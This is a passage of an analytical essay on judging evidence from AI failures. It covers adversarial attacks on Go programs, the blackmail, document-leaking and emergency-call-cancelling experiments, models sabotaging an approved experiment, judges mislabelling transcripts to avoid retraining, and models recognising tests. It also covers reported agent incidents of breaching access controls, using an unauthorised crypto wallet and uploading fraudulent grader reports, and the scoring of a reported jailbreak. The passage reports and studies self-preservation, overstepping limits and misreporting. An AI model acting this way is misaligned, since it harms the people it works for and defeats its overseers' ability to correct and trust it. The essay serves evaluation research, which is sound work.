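The vision transformer helped to narrow down the cause. KataGo's developer had suggested that convolutional networks might be to blame, because they learn local rules that fail on large groups. But the vision transformer, which is not a convolutional network, also lost to rings and misjudged them even on a small 11 by 11 board. Tseng and colleagues now suspect the training method, because a program that learns only by playing against itself may never explore the positions it misjudges.

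*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports more success with a network that mixes both designs. On 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues, the network cut the estimated chance of a successful attack from 70% to 24%. But Ju and colleagues did not train a new attacker against their network. Both repairs that used extra training had also looked good against old attackers, so the 24% may not hold against a new one. KataGo's *Extra Networks* web page describes training to fix particular blind spots as still under way in 2025.

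### One success proves an ability

Suppose a developer argues that a model is safe to release because it lacks the chemistry knowledge to help someone make a weapon. This is a claim about every possible input, so one correct and detailed answer refutes it, even if the red team needed 10,000 attempts to get it. The number of attempts still matters for estimating how often the model would help a real attacker.

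The success has to be one that neither luck nor the attacker's own help could explain. A model could guess the right answer from four options, but it could not guess the two 100-digit prime factors of a 200-digit number, which anyone can check by multiplying. The number of attempts also matters, because a lucky guess becomes likely if the red team tries often enough. Deeb and Roger's tests of unlearning addressed the attacker's help by using facts that could not be worked out from those in the retraining data.

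One demonstration can also establish what attackers are able to do. The Go expert on Wang's team who learned the ring attack beat KataGo even after giving it nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would beat any opponent practically every time, so luck is not a plausible explanation.

For comparison, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026 with a two-stone advantage. According to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese news report, observers had expected Shin to lose the match and would have counted a single win as a success. Shin played a newer version of KataGo, so the two results are not directly comparable, but they give some idea of how large an advantage the ring attack provided.

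A single failure is much weaker evidence that a system lacks an ability. KataGo could have lost one ring of stones by accident, as strong players sometimes lose groups they understand. The evidence that it does not understand rings comes from hundreds of games, several versions of the attack and repeated attempts to fix the weakness.

### Cost, transfer and return after repair

Before finding the ring attack, Wang and colleagues found one that tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. This attacker won 99.9% of games when KataGo did not look ahead. Training it took 20 days on one graphics processor, about 0.13% of the computing used for KataGo, while training the ring attacker took 2,223 days, or 14%.

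The passing attack took so little compute that many people could have found it, which made it a pressing problem for anyone using KataGo without search. But a hand-written rule about when KataGo may pass stopped it, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the research team's website, contrasts this easy repair with the difficulty of fixing the ring problem. The ring attack took more compute, but it taught researchers more about Go programs because it worked on other programs and came back after repairs. Without those two results, it would have taught them very little, however much compute it took.

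An attacker who searches one system for long enough will find a failure, so an attack is more informative when it also works on a system the attacker never searched. Wang's attacking program had trained only against KataGo. Without further training, it won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. The attacking program loses to amateurs, so it should win almost no games against superhuman programs unless they share a weakness with KataGo. Even these low win rates are therefore strong evidence of a shared weakness. People using the same strategy have since beaten both of these programs and two more, FineArt and Sai.

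A failure that returns after a repair shows that the repair fixed an example and not the cause. How much researchers learn from this depends on what they expected. Rando sees little value in another jailbreak that gets past a patch, because researchers already expect patches to fail. A repair should have been most likely to work in Go, because KataGo was far stronger than any human, its opponents could only make legal moves, and the weakness was simple enough to explain to a beginner. The failure of repairs there was therefore more informative.

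But the repairs did make attacks harder. The original attacker won 97% of games against a KataGo that examined 4,096 positions per move, while the separately trained attacker stalled at 4% against the nine-round version with the same amount of search. Checking only whether the ring attack still existed would have missed this improvement.

Transfer and persistence mean less if the attacker has powers that no real attacker would have. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) describes attacks on programs that had learned simplified poker and other small games by playing against themselves. The attacks worked across five training methods and seven games, and the programs did not recover with more training. But the attacker could remove some of the victim's legal moves, and any player would do worse without its best moves. The study therefore compared this attacker with one that removed moves at random.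 In one family of poker games, the deliberate attacker did 2.2 times as much damage as the random one in a small version and 4.8 times as much in the largest. The comparison shows that these programs depend heavily on a few important decisions, but not that an opponent who has to follow the rules could exploit this.

### The security engineer's objection

A security engineer might object that weighing failures in this way is too generous, because any successful attack shows that the design is flawed, and evaluators who are allowed to excuse some failures will end up excusing too many. Nasr and colleagues similarly write that a defence cannot be considered robust if it fails against any adaptive attack. Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker needs only one way through, so a defender has to show that there is none.

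The engineer is right to worry about excuses, because people who have built a defence, or want to use one, can easily persuade themselves that a failure doesn't count. The inventors of the seven defences that Athalye and colleagues broke had all argued that their methods would withstand a well-informed attacker, and reviewers at a leading conference had accepted the papers. Most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

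Cryptographers are just as strict, but they set the standard before the attack. Breaking a cipher with a 128-bit key should take about 2¹²⁸ steps, enough to try every key. In 2011 cryptographers found an attack on the widely used cipher AES-128 that takes about 2¹²⁶ steps, roughly a quarter as many. At a trillion steps per second, the attack would still take more than a billion billion years. Cryptographers call it a break because it takes fewer steps than the cipher was supposed to require. A small shortcut can also lead to a larger one, so they want to know about it long before an attack becomes practical.

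The same custom explains why some successful attacks do not count against a design. Trying every key will always break AES eventually, and nobody regards that as a flaw in AES. If any successful attack meant that a design was bad, every cipher with a finite key would be badly designed.

Under this custom, evaluators of AI systems would not decide which failures to excuse. Only the limits stated beforehand would determine whether a failure refutes the claim, regardless of how expensive, impractical or alarming the attack was.

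A developer could still make the claim easy to defend by setting the limits very low. Nasr and colleagues warn against treating a defence as secure in the cryptographic sense if graphics processors can break it in 24 hours. A claim that the defence withstands 23 hours of such an attack might be true, but a buyer could see how weak it was. If the developer says only that the system is "robust", with no limits on the attacker, the engineer's rule applies and any failure counts against the claim.

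## Failures produced by contrived scenarios

Some tests have no attacker and measure a model's *propensity*, meaning what it tends to do when nobody asks it for anything harmful. The model usually works as an *agent*, a program that can send emails, edit files or run code to finish a task. The evaluator invents the situation and can keep rewriting it until the model misbehaves, so a long enough search may be as certain to produce a failure as an unrestricted attack.

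### The blackmail experiments

The best-known example is *Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 study by Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere. In its main scenario, a model works towards a goal for a fictional company and can read the company's email. The emails reveal that an executive plans to shut the model down and is having an affair. *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations*, a forum post about the study, identifies two pressures in the design, the threat of replacement and a conflict between the model's goal and the company's direction.

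All 16 models in the study resorted to blackmail at least sometimes, according to the news report *Anthropic made LLMs choose between failing and misbehaving and they blackmailed executives*. A single blackmail email is therefore no evidence about which of the 16 is safer, and any comparison has to use how often each model resorted to blackmail. *From 8B to Frontier*, which repeated the experiment on 22 models in May 2026, gives the rate for Claude Opus 4 as 96%.

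The rate depends on what the judge counts as blackmail. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a later paper that uses the same test, has its judge count veiled threats but not responses that only consider blackmail. Telling the employee's boss about the affair to get the employee fired doesn't count either, because the model demands nothing in return, so a model could do serious harm and still have a blackmail rate of zero.

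The 2025 study also tested models without the conflict of goals, leaving only the threat of shutdown. Hubinger, who heads Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, reports that blackmail still occurred. In the 2026 repeat, the results varied between models. DeepSeek Chat resorted to blackmail in 24% of runs with only the threat of shutdown, compared with 72% under both pressures. Several smaller models hardly ever did so unless both were present.

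The repeat also used two other scenarios from the 2025 study. In one, the agent can leak confidential documents. In the other, the executive is trapped in a room with too little oxygen, and the agent can cancel the emergency call. These are some of the results, from 100 runs of each scenario:

| Model | Blackmail | Leaking documents | Cancelling the emergency call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
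| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0% | 49% | 11% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 28% | 78% | 85% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 54% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95% | 97% | 86% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 94% | 98% | 100% |

An evaluator who tried only the blackmail scenario would have given both Qwen and Claude a score of zero. *From 8B to Frontier* attributes Qwen's score to its inability to carry out the plan, not to reluctance.

Small changes to the instructions could matter as much as the choice of model. GPT-4.1 used blackmail in 91% of runs, but in only 9% when a rule against jeopardising human safety was added to its instructions. The same addition made little difference to DeepSeek Chat (72% without it, 74% with it). A blackmail rate therefore describes a model in one scenario with one set of instructions.

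### The comparison with talking apes

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute criticise the study along with other research on *scheming*, an AI system's covert, strategic pursuit of goals that people did not intend it to have. They compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language, when researchers reported the most impressive signs their animals made without asking how often such signs would turn up by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace eventually recorded and counted everything a chimpanzee called Nim signed, and found that the trainers had been prompting the right signs without realising it.

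One complaint is that anecdotes about AI failures often leave out important details. In one widely repeated story, GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and pretended to be blind so that the worker would solve a CAPTCHA for it. The retellings usually omit that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and operated the browser for the model.

Summerfield and colleagues also find that many studies lack a control condition. If a study compares a model only with perfect behaviour, any random error can look like scheming. One study of chess-playing models counted unexpected moves as possible attempts to confuse the opponent, although a model may simply have played badly. The researchers suggest testing the same conflict under a harmless cover story. A model told both to finish its work and to shut down will sometimes finish its work, which sounds sinister. The comparison could be a model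 told to recommend one dessert but given information that another is better. If it wavers just as often, the first result seemed sinister only because of the shutdown story.

They object that the blackmail scenario pushed models towards blackmail by blocking other ways of reaching the goal and putting them under strong pressure. They accept that the study shows models can produce blackmail. But they point out that an actor who plays a gangster convincingly may be harmless offstage, and they think the study reveals little about how often models would resort to blackmail in less contrived situations.

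They are right that nobody should read 96% as a forecast. How often a model misbehaves in use depends on both how often it meets a given situation and what it does there, and the experiment measured only what it does. An extremely rare situation could still come up every day in a large enough service, but one as contrived as the blackmail scenario might never come up.

### Why a strange scenario can still count

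A contrived failure is much better evidence against a more ambitious claim, such as a developer's statement that its model never blackmails anyone. Hubinger agrees that many people in the model's position would resort to blackmail, but thinks Anthropic should "pretty much never" want its model Claude to act out of self-preservation. The scenario's design left the model few good ways to reach its goal, but the model always had the option of failing. In 67% of its responses, Gemma 3 12B noted the opportunity for blackmail but took a harmless course instead, such as sending ordinary persuasive emails.

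Real use can also be stranger than critics expect. The forum post *AIs will be used in "unhinged" configurations* describes programmers who leave coding agents running overnight, unsupervised, in a loop that repeats one instruction until the task is done. In some set-ups, 3–5% of simultaneous requests to Google's Gemini models ended in an endless cycle of reasoning. During ordinary coding work at Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 used a setting whose name included a warning that anyone who misused it would be fired. These examples support testing models under pressure and without supervision. They give less support to a scenario that combines a shutdown, an affair and an agent with no acceptable way to succeed, because they show that each kind of strain occurs but don't show all of them occurring together.

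### Limiting the evaluator's search

In their follow-up, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) describe how they search for failures. They think of a situation in which a failure would do harm, write it as a simulated workplace, let an automated auditor run it, and read the transcripts. Once they find a striking failure, they keep the scenario unchanged and run it 20 times on each model.

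In one scenario, the agent works on a fictional AI project and objects to an experiment that its managers have approved. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs and interfered openly in eight more. Kimi K2.6 took one covert action in 20 runs, and the other ten models took none in a combined 200 runs. Fresh runs reduce the risk of relying on one unusual transcript, but they don't correct for a scenario that suits one model's weaknesses. Lynch and colleagues developed this scenario mainly on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so another model may have had no failures only because nobody looked for a version in which it would fail. Even without that problem, a model with no failures in 20 runs could have a true failure rate as high as 16%. The team therefore warns against using the rates to rank models.

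Another experiment in the follow-up has the kind of control that Summerfield and colleagues ask for. Models judged 18 transcripts in which another model had refused its operator's instructions on ethical grounds, for example by declining to help run a surveillance system. The correct label was "non-compliant". One version of the prompt told the judge that developers would use transcripts with this label to train such behaviour out of future models. Another version attached that consequence to the opposite label. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4% of calls with the first version and 3.3% with the second. Since the transcripts were the same, the difference must come from the stated consequence.

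The team then offered the judges a third option, to decline to label the transcript. Opus 4.8 still gave the wrong label in 16.7% of calls under the first version. This result is harder to attribute to the lack of an option to decline, although the transcripts were about subjects that Claude models often treat as morally important. Models from other companies gave far fewer wrong labels, but they might do worse on subjects chosen with them in mind.

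A control can also simply leave out the pressure. *PropensityBench* (2025) gave models simulated dangerous tools in 5,874 scenarios. Scale AI reports that the models made harmful choices 18.6% of the time without pressure and 46.9% with it. Pressure explains much of the higher rate, but it can't explain the harmful choices the models made without it.

In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues vary 12 features of the environment and estimate how much each one changes the rate of unsanctioned behaviour. They also take precautions against *circular analysis*, which means using the same results both to select what to study and to draw conclusions about it. An evaluator makes this mistake by running a thousand scenarios, keeping the ten worst, and reporting the failure rate from those same runs. The remedy is to choose the scenarios with one set of runs, measure the rate with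 another, and report how many scenarios were discarded.

### Propensity bounds

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, limits the search to realistic prompts. The evaluator describes a behaviour in ordinary words, and a program learns to write natural-sounding prompts that bring it out. The method then calculates a *propensity bound*, a lower limit on how often and how strongly the model's responses show the behaviour. According to a summary on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page, Transluce applied this to open models from families such as Llama and Qwen.

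As in importance sampling, the method draws responses from a second source that shows the behaviour more readily, such as a steered copy of the model. *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (2026), which reuses the measure, defines it as a score for the behaviour plus a correction for how likely the tested model was to give the same response. In the simplest case, every response y from the second source shows the behaviour. If that source gives y with probability q(y) and the tested model gives it with probability p(y), then

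log P(behaviour) ≥ average of log(p(y)/q(y))

Suppose the second source gives two responses equally often, and the tested model is 10 times less likely to give one and 1,000 times less likely to give the other. Averaging the logarithms gives a factor of 100, so the tested model must show the behaviour at least 1% of the time. Its actual probability of giving one of these two responses is 5% + 0.05%, or just over 5%. The bound can be far below the true rate, but it can exceed that rate only through sampling error or scoring mistakes.

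That makes the bound useful for showing that a behaviour is common enough to worry about. It can't support a developer's claim that the behaviour is rare, since a low bound may only mean that the second source was a poor guide. The bound also applies to the prompts that the program wrote. Like the perplexity limit on jailbreaks, the requirement for natural language excludes text that no person would type, but it doesn't show how many people would type these particular prompts.

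### Models that recognise the test

The newest Claude and GPT models in the 2026 repeat resorted to blackmail in at most 1% of runs. Anthropic has reported substantial progress on the original scenarios, so the models may be better behaved. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 said in its responses that the blackmail scenario was a test, and a reader of *From 8B to Frontier* suggested that such recognition might explain the low rates. A model that refrains only when it detects a test would get the same score of zero as a model that would never blackmail anyone. For similar reasons, Redwood Research's *Behavioral red-teaming is unlikely to produce clear, strong evidence* argues that searching for a model's worst behaviour is unlikely to provide strong evidence that the model is not scheming.

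Recognizing a test could also make a model behave worse, if it treats the scenario as a story and plays its part. In 12 of 20 runs of the sabotage scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in an evaluation, more often than any other model did. It sabotaged the experiment covertly in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8. These numbers are too small to show whether suspicion made any difference. Lynch and colleagues chose their main examples from transcripts in which the model did not mention a test, but a model may detect one without writing it down.

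A model that misbehaves because it thinks a situation is fictional may also misbehave in real use, since it may mistake real events for fiction. *AIs will be used in “unhinged” configurations* describes how Gemini 3 accused a user of fabricating evidence that the year was 2025. It also cites a finding that models comply with harmful requests more readily when there seem to be no real consequences.

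More realistic scenarios would reduce the problem. Questionnaires about what a model would do in a hypothetical situation are among the least realistic tests. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue that they are a poor guide to how agents behave, because agents can actually carry out the behaviour. For simulated workplaces, Lynch and colleagues ask whether a similar situation could plausibly arise in a real deployment and whether the model would act there as it did in the test. Both questions call for judgement. The first is easier to answer for deployment simulations that continue real past conversations, because the situation has already arisen.

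### Failures that nobody sought

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI set up a web page to disclose such incidents. Forlini reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) that the page listed 19 cases by mid-October. In one, a model working on a research task got past a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. In another, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it and used the money to complete a task. In the most recent case, a model that OpenAI used as a grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings.

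The website and the wallet were real, and nobody had written these situations to make a model misbehave. The cases therefore show that agents sometimes break rules even when no evaluator is looking for trouble, which the blackmail experiments could not show. Lynch and colleagues also describe a real case of attempted coercion, in which a volunteer rejected an agent's contribution to a software project and the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind.

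The OpenAI cases still differ from ordinary use. According to Kanchwala's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*, the six that OpenAI disclosed in September involved unreleased models in training and evaluation. Training may also have encouraged the models to misbehave. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whom Forlini quotes, argues that automated graders had probably rewarded cheating they did not detect. In the hospital case, the grader marked some of the model's responses correct. But this pressure came from the developer's normal methods, so it is part of the risk and not a flaw in the evidence.

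The 19 cases don't show how common such behaviour is. The rate would be about one in 500 if they came from 10,000 agent runs, but about one in 500,000 if they came from ten million. OpenAI discovered most of them months after they happened, so there may be others it hasn't found. It has since extended its monitoring, which could lengthen the list even if the models' behaviour improves. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company has said that neither it nor the wider field has a clear standard for reporting such cases.

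Collecting more incidents does not solve this. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue kept by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and tried to deceive. The catalogue is useful for learning what forms misbehaviour takes, but it has no count of the runs in which nothing went wrong.

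Developers can supply that count. OpenAI's monitoring system has reviewed tens of millions of runs by its internal coding agents, according to AiNews' *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using models to find failures in conversations with the public from the way users respond. If a developer checked a random sample of a million runs and found 19 failures, it could estimate a rate of about 11 to 30 per million, plus any failures its monitor missed.

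## Grading a reported jailbreak: the Claude Fable 5 case

Officials sometimes have to respond to one reported failure long before anyone can estimate how often such failures happen. In June 2026 the US government acted on a report that researchers had jailbroken Claude Fable 5, and nobody could use the model for about two and a half weeks. The dispute led to two proposals for grading jailbreaks by how dangerous they are.

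### The order of 12 June

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. A jailbreak that got past all of Fable 5's safeguards would give those abilities to anyone who had it.

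Within days, US officials received reports that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken Fable 5, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS). On 12 June the Commerce Department put both models under export control and barred foreign nationals from using them. The US government had never used these powers to restrict an AI model before.

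Americans lost access too, although the order did not apply to them. The law firm Steptoe explains in *The AI in Your Practice Can Vanish by Government Order* that giving a controlled product to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

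On 26 June the government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the outcome a "fragile truce" between the company and the administration.

### What each side said

Nearly everything public about the contents of the Amazon report comes from Anthropic, which had a commercial interest in showing that the report was harmless. These points rest on its word:

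- Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one.
- Less capable models could do the same.
- The government's letter gave no details of its concern, and by 12 June officials had described the evidence only verbally.
- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, later examined Fable 5's old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

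Anthropic's account also became more detailed over time. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, issued on the day of the order, mentions a small number of minor, previously known vulnerabilities. Anthropic first mentioned the exploit code in its 30 June account.

The administration attributed the report to a "highly credible trusted partner" but never published its full reasoning. According to CNAS, the Commerce Department acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. *Suspending Fable 5 access*, an anonymous web post, cites an Axios report in which an official said that another company's claim to have jailbroken Mythos had alarmed the administration. Outsiders cannot tell whether officials had seen stronger evidence than Anthropic describes.

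Anthropic argued that a narrow jailbreak should not lead to the recall of a model used by hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would stop every leading developer from releasing new models. The argument is sound if officials know only that a jailbreak exists. Skilled teams attack every important release as soon as it comes out, so officials would probably receive a report of a jailbreak whether the safeguards were weak or strong.

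But officials knew more than that, and the contents of the report may have been more alarming than its existence. Waiting was also risky. If the jailbreak had exposed everything Mythos 5 can do, attackers might have used it within hours, whereas the government could reverse an export control, as it did. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants them to use a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

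The jailbreak's narrowness doesn't settle the dispute either. A technique that works on only one program is still an emergency if it reveals an unknown flaw in software that most banks use. Anthropic's better argument is that the jailbreak provided no *uplift*, meaning that attackers could already do the same things with other tools.

To test this, Anthropic gave the same problems to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, at least eight, could reproduce the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model. If these results are right, attackers could still get this help from other models after Fable 5 was withdrawn.

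The comparison is the right kind of test, but Anthropic's account leaves out details that would affect the result, such as the prompts, the number of tries and the number of false alarms. Finding a flaw is much easier for a model that has been told which file contains it than for one that must search a whole program. The comparison also covered only what the technique had produced so far. If Amazon's researchers had tried the technique only on code with simple flaws, weaker models would match the results even if it could unlock much more. Finding out would require trying it on code with flaws that other models miss.

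### "No universal jailbreak" and the UK institute's result

Anthropic also pointed out that nobody had found anything worse. Before the launch, its own staff, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and several private organisations had spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, which Anthropic describes as a method that unblocks a wide range of cyber capabilities.

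Yet the UK institute had found some kind of jailbreak, which Anthropic recorded in Fable 5's model card, the document that describes a model and its testing. According to CNAS's summary of the card, the institute developed a jailbreak for single-turn conversations within hours and extended it within days to multi-turn agentic workflows, in which the model carries out a series of steps.

Both statements can be true. The summary reports how long an exchange the jailbreak worked over and how long it took to develop, but not how many kinds of request it unlocked or how useful the answers were. A jailbreak could work throughout a long task and still unlock only that kind of task.

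Even so, a reader told only that thousands of hours had produced no universal jailbreak would probably not guess that one team had produced a working one in just hours. The same institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours in April 2026, so a few hours of its work can be a serious test. Anthropic's statement also doesn't quantify "a wide range", so it is hard to say what result would have contradicted it.

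The statement also says that every potential jailbreak disclosed to Anthropic had produced either harmless answers or minor findings with no uplift specific to Mythos. If that includes the institute's jailbreak, the answers it produced must have been of little use to an attacker. This is possible, but it is a stronger claim than saying that no universal jailbreak exists, and it needs its own evidence.

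### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published an early draft of a severity scale that it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Its model was the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which the security industry uses to rate software flaws, as Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* explains. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale covers only hacking and scores a jailbreak on four axes:

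- *Capability gain* is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score of 4 is for output at the level of a domain expert, or output that greatly speeds up such experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
- *Breadth* is the number of different targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
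- *Ease of weaponization* is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack, for someone who already knows the technique.
- *Discoverability* is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A public technique gets full marks, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can score 0.

The first axis, capability gain, depends on how much hacking expertise the model supplies, whereas the third, ease of weaponization, depends on how much skill with language models the attacker needs. A jailbreak that produces many false leads has a lower capability gain, because the attacker needs expertise to pick out the real ones.

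The evaluator adds the four scores and converts the total into a level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the evaluator stops scoring and rates the jailbreak CJS-0.

Adding the scores makes sense if each works like a logarithm. Suppose every extra point on any axis triples the expected harm. A jailbreak that scores one point higher on three axes then has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 times the expected harm. A jailbreak that scores 0 for breadth can still do harm through an attack on one vulnerability. But if attackers gain no capability, there is no extra harm to multiply, however easy or well known the technique is. Adding the other three scores cannot express this, so the scale needs the separate rule for zero capability gain.

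Evaluators may raise the calculated level but not lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of when they might raise it: a single output is dangerous enough to require a response, no fix is available in the near term, or the jailbreak becomes materially worse when combined with other open findings. The first would cover the unknown flaw in banking software, even if the jailbreak were narrow and unreliable.

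Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that got a model to find this flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have received a high score because it would have given attackers a way into a great many systems. If a jailbreak gets a model to do the same thing today, the capability gain is zero because the flaw is public and every scanner now detects it.

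### The four axes from CNAS

CNAS published its proposal on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline. The proposal also has four axes, but they are not limited to hacking and do not produce a number.

| What the evaluator asks | CJS scale | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| How much more can attackers do than before? | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many tasks does the jailbreak work on? | Breadth, within hacking | Universality, within and across domains |
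| How long an exchange does it work for? | No separate axis | Depth |
| How much skill does it take to use? | Ease of weaponization | Partly covered by diffusion |
| How many people can get hold of it? | Discoverability | Diffusion |

Depth ranges from a single question and answer, through longer conversations, to an agent working unsupervised for a long time. It matters because a serious attack usually takes many steps, so a jailbreak that fails after the first reply may be of little use. The UK institute's jailbreak of Fable 5 became much deeper within days. On the CJS scale, the same progress would count only if it also affected one of the other scores, for example by letting the attacker do more.

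The two proposals also differ in who would do the work. Anthropic offers its scale as a shared language for developers and governments. CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to receive reports, reproduce each attack and its variants, try them on other companies' models and assess the risk. The response would depend on that assessment and could range from patching the jailbreak to verifying users' identities or, in the most serious cases, cutting off public access.

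### Scoring the Amazon report

On Anthropic's account, the Amazon report scores zero for capability gain, because other models could produce everything in it. The scoring stops there, and the report is CJS-0. To see how much depends on that first score, we can fill in the other axes anyway:

| Axis | Likely score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Zero on Anthropic's account, unknown on the government's | Weaker models matched the outputs that Anthropic describes |
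| Breadth | Above zero | The technique found more than one vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponization | Uncertain | The model wrote one exploit demonstration, but nobody has reported a working attack |
| Discoverability | Anywhere from zero to high | Amazon reported it privately, but researchers found it within three days of release |

The last row shows a gap in the draft: a technique can score 0 for discoverability either because it takes months of specialist work to find or because a trusted reporter keeps it secret. If Amazon's team could find this technique in three days, other people probably could too, so secrecy would give little protection. CNAS's mention of several other companies also suggests this, if they used a similar technique. Anthropic's public statement outlined the technique, which would raise the score further.

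The level is therefore zero if Anthropic is right about uplift, and could be high if the technique gives access to what Mythos 5 can do. Publishing the other three scores would not have resolved the dispute, because the two sides disagreed about uplift.

Anthropic called the behaviour a borderline case that involved only routine defensive work. It deliberately sets its classifiers to block some probably harmless requests so that fewer harmful ones get through, and it placed the reported jailbreaks of Fable 5 within this safety margin. But in the list of blocked uses published with the scale, Anthropic puts exploit development in a more serious category, "high-risk dual use", and says that it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. The exploit demonstration seems to belong in that category. It could still have zero capability gain, but the safeguards let through something they were probably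 meant to stop.

Anthropic trained a new classifier in response and reports that it blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Poireault (2026) repeats the figure in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, but nobody has published an independent measurement. A persistent attacker might still get through, but Anthropic says what gets through is not detailed enough to help them, which matters more here than the percentage.

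The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 passes it to Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic says can find the same vulnerabilities. If Anthropic is right about uplift, the fix did little to keep this information from attackers, though it may still help against more dangerous uses of the same technique.

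### Who does the scoring

Anthropic has an interest in low scores for jailbreaks of its own models. The rule against lowering a level gives only limited protection, since a developer can assign CJS-0 at the start by judging the capability gain to be zero. In the Fable 5 case, Anthropic wrote the scale, ran the comparison with other models and described the results.

Other scorers have interests too. Amazon reported the jailbreak and is now helping to draft the scale. A company that sells competing models might gain from a high score, and officials who have just shut down a popular product might be reluctant to rate the jailbreak that prompted the shutdown as informational.

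Under CNAS's proposal, government testers would reproduce the attack themselves, which would deal with most of this. They would need the technique, the list of vulnerabilities and access to several companies' models. They could publish the comparison, including how many tries each model had and how many of its findings were false, without publishing the technique. Anthropic has promised to share significant jailbreaks and new safeguards with the government for independent testing, which would make this check possible.

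### A baseline that rises

Log4Shell scores zero today both because attackers can find the flaw without a jailbreak and because defenders have had years to detect and repair it. When the baseline is another AI model, the first reason may hold without the second. For example, three widely available models may be able to find a flaw that nobody has repaired yet. A jailbreak that finds the same flaw adds little to what attackers can do, but anyone running the software is still in danger.

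Anthropic answers that if many models can find a flaw, it is better to let Fable 5 find it too, so that defenders can fix it. This is reasonable for software whose owners look for flaws and fix them quickly, but less reassuring for hospital equipment or old industrial machinery, whose flaws may go unfixed for years.

Scoring against a moving baseline can also hide gradual growth in what attackers can do. Suppose each of ten successive models lets attackers do 10% more than the best tool already available. Every jailbreak would score low for capability gain, yet by the tenth model attackers could do about 2.6 times as much as at the start. CVSS avoids this problem because a software flaw's base score is meant to stay the same over time. Evaluators could give each jailbreak a second score against a fixed baseline, such as the tools available on 1 January 2026. They could use the first score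 to help decide whether withdrawing one model would reduce the danger, and the second to measure how far the danger had grown.

If attackers can jailbreak two companies' models to get the same dangerous help, each company can point to the other's model and claim zero gain. Both claims would be accurate, but neither company would have a reason to fix its own model. The baseline should therefore include only what people can get from other models without a jailbreak. By Anthropic's account, its comparison met this condition because the other models found the vulnerabilities without one.

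### Several narrow jailbreaks together

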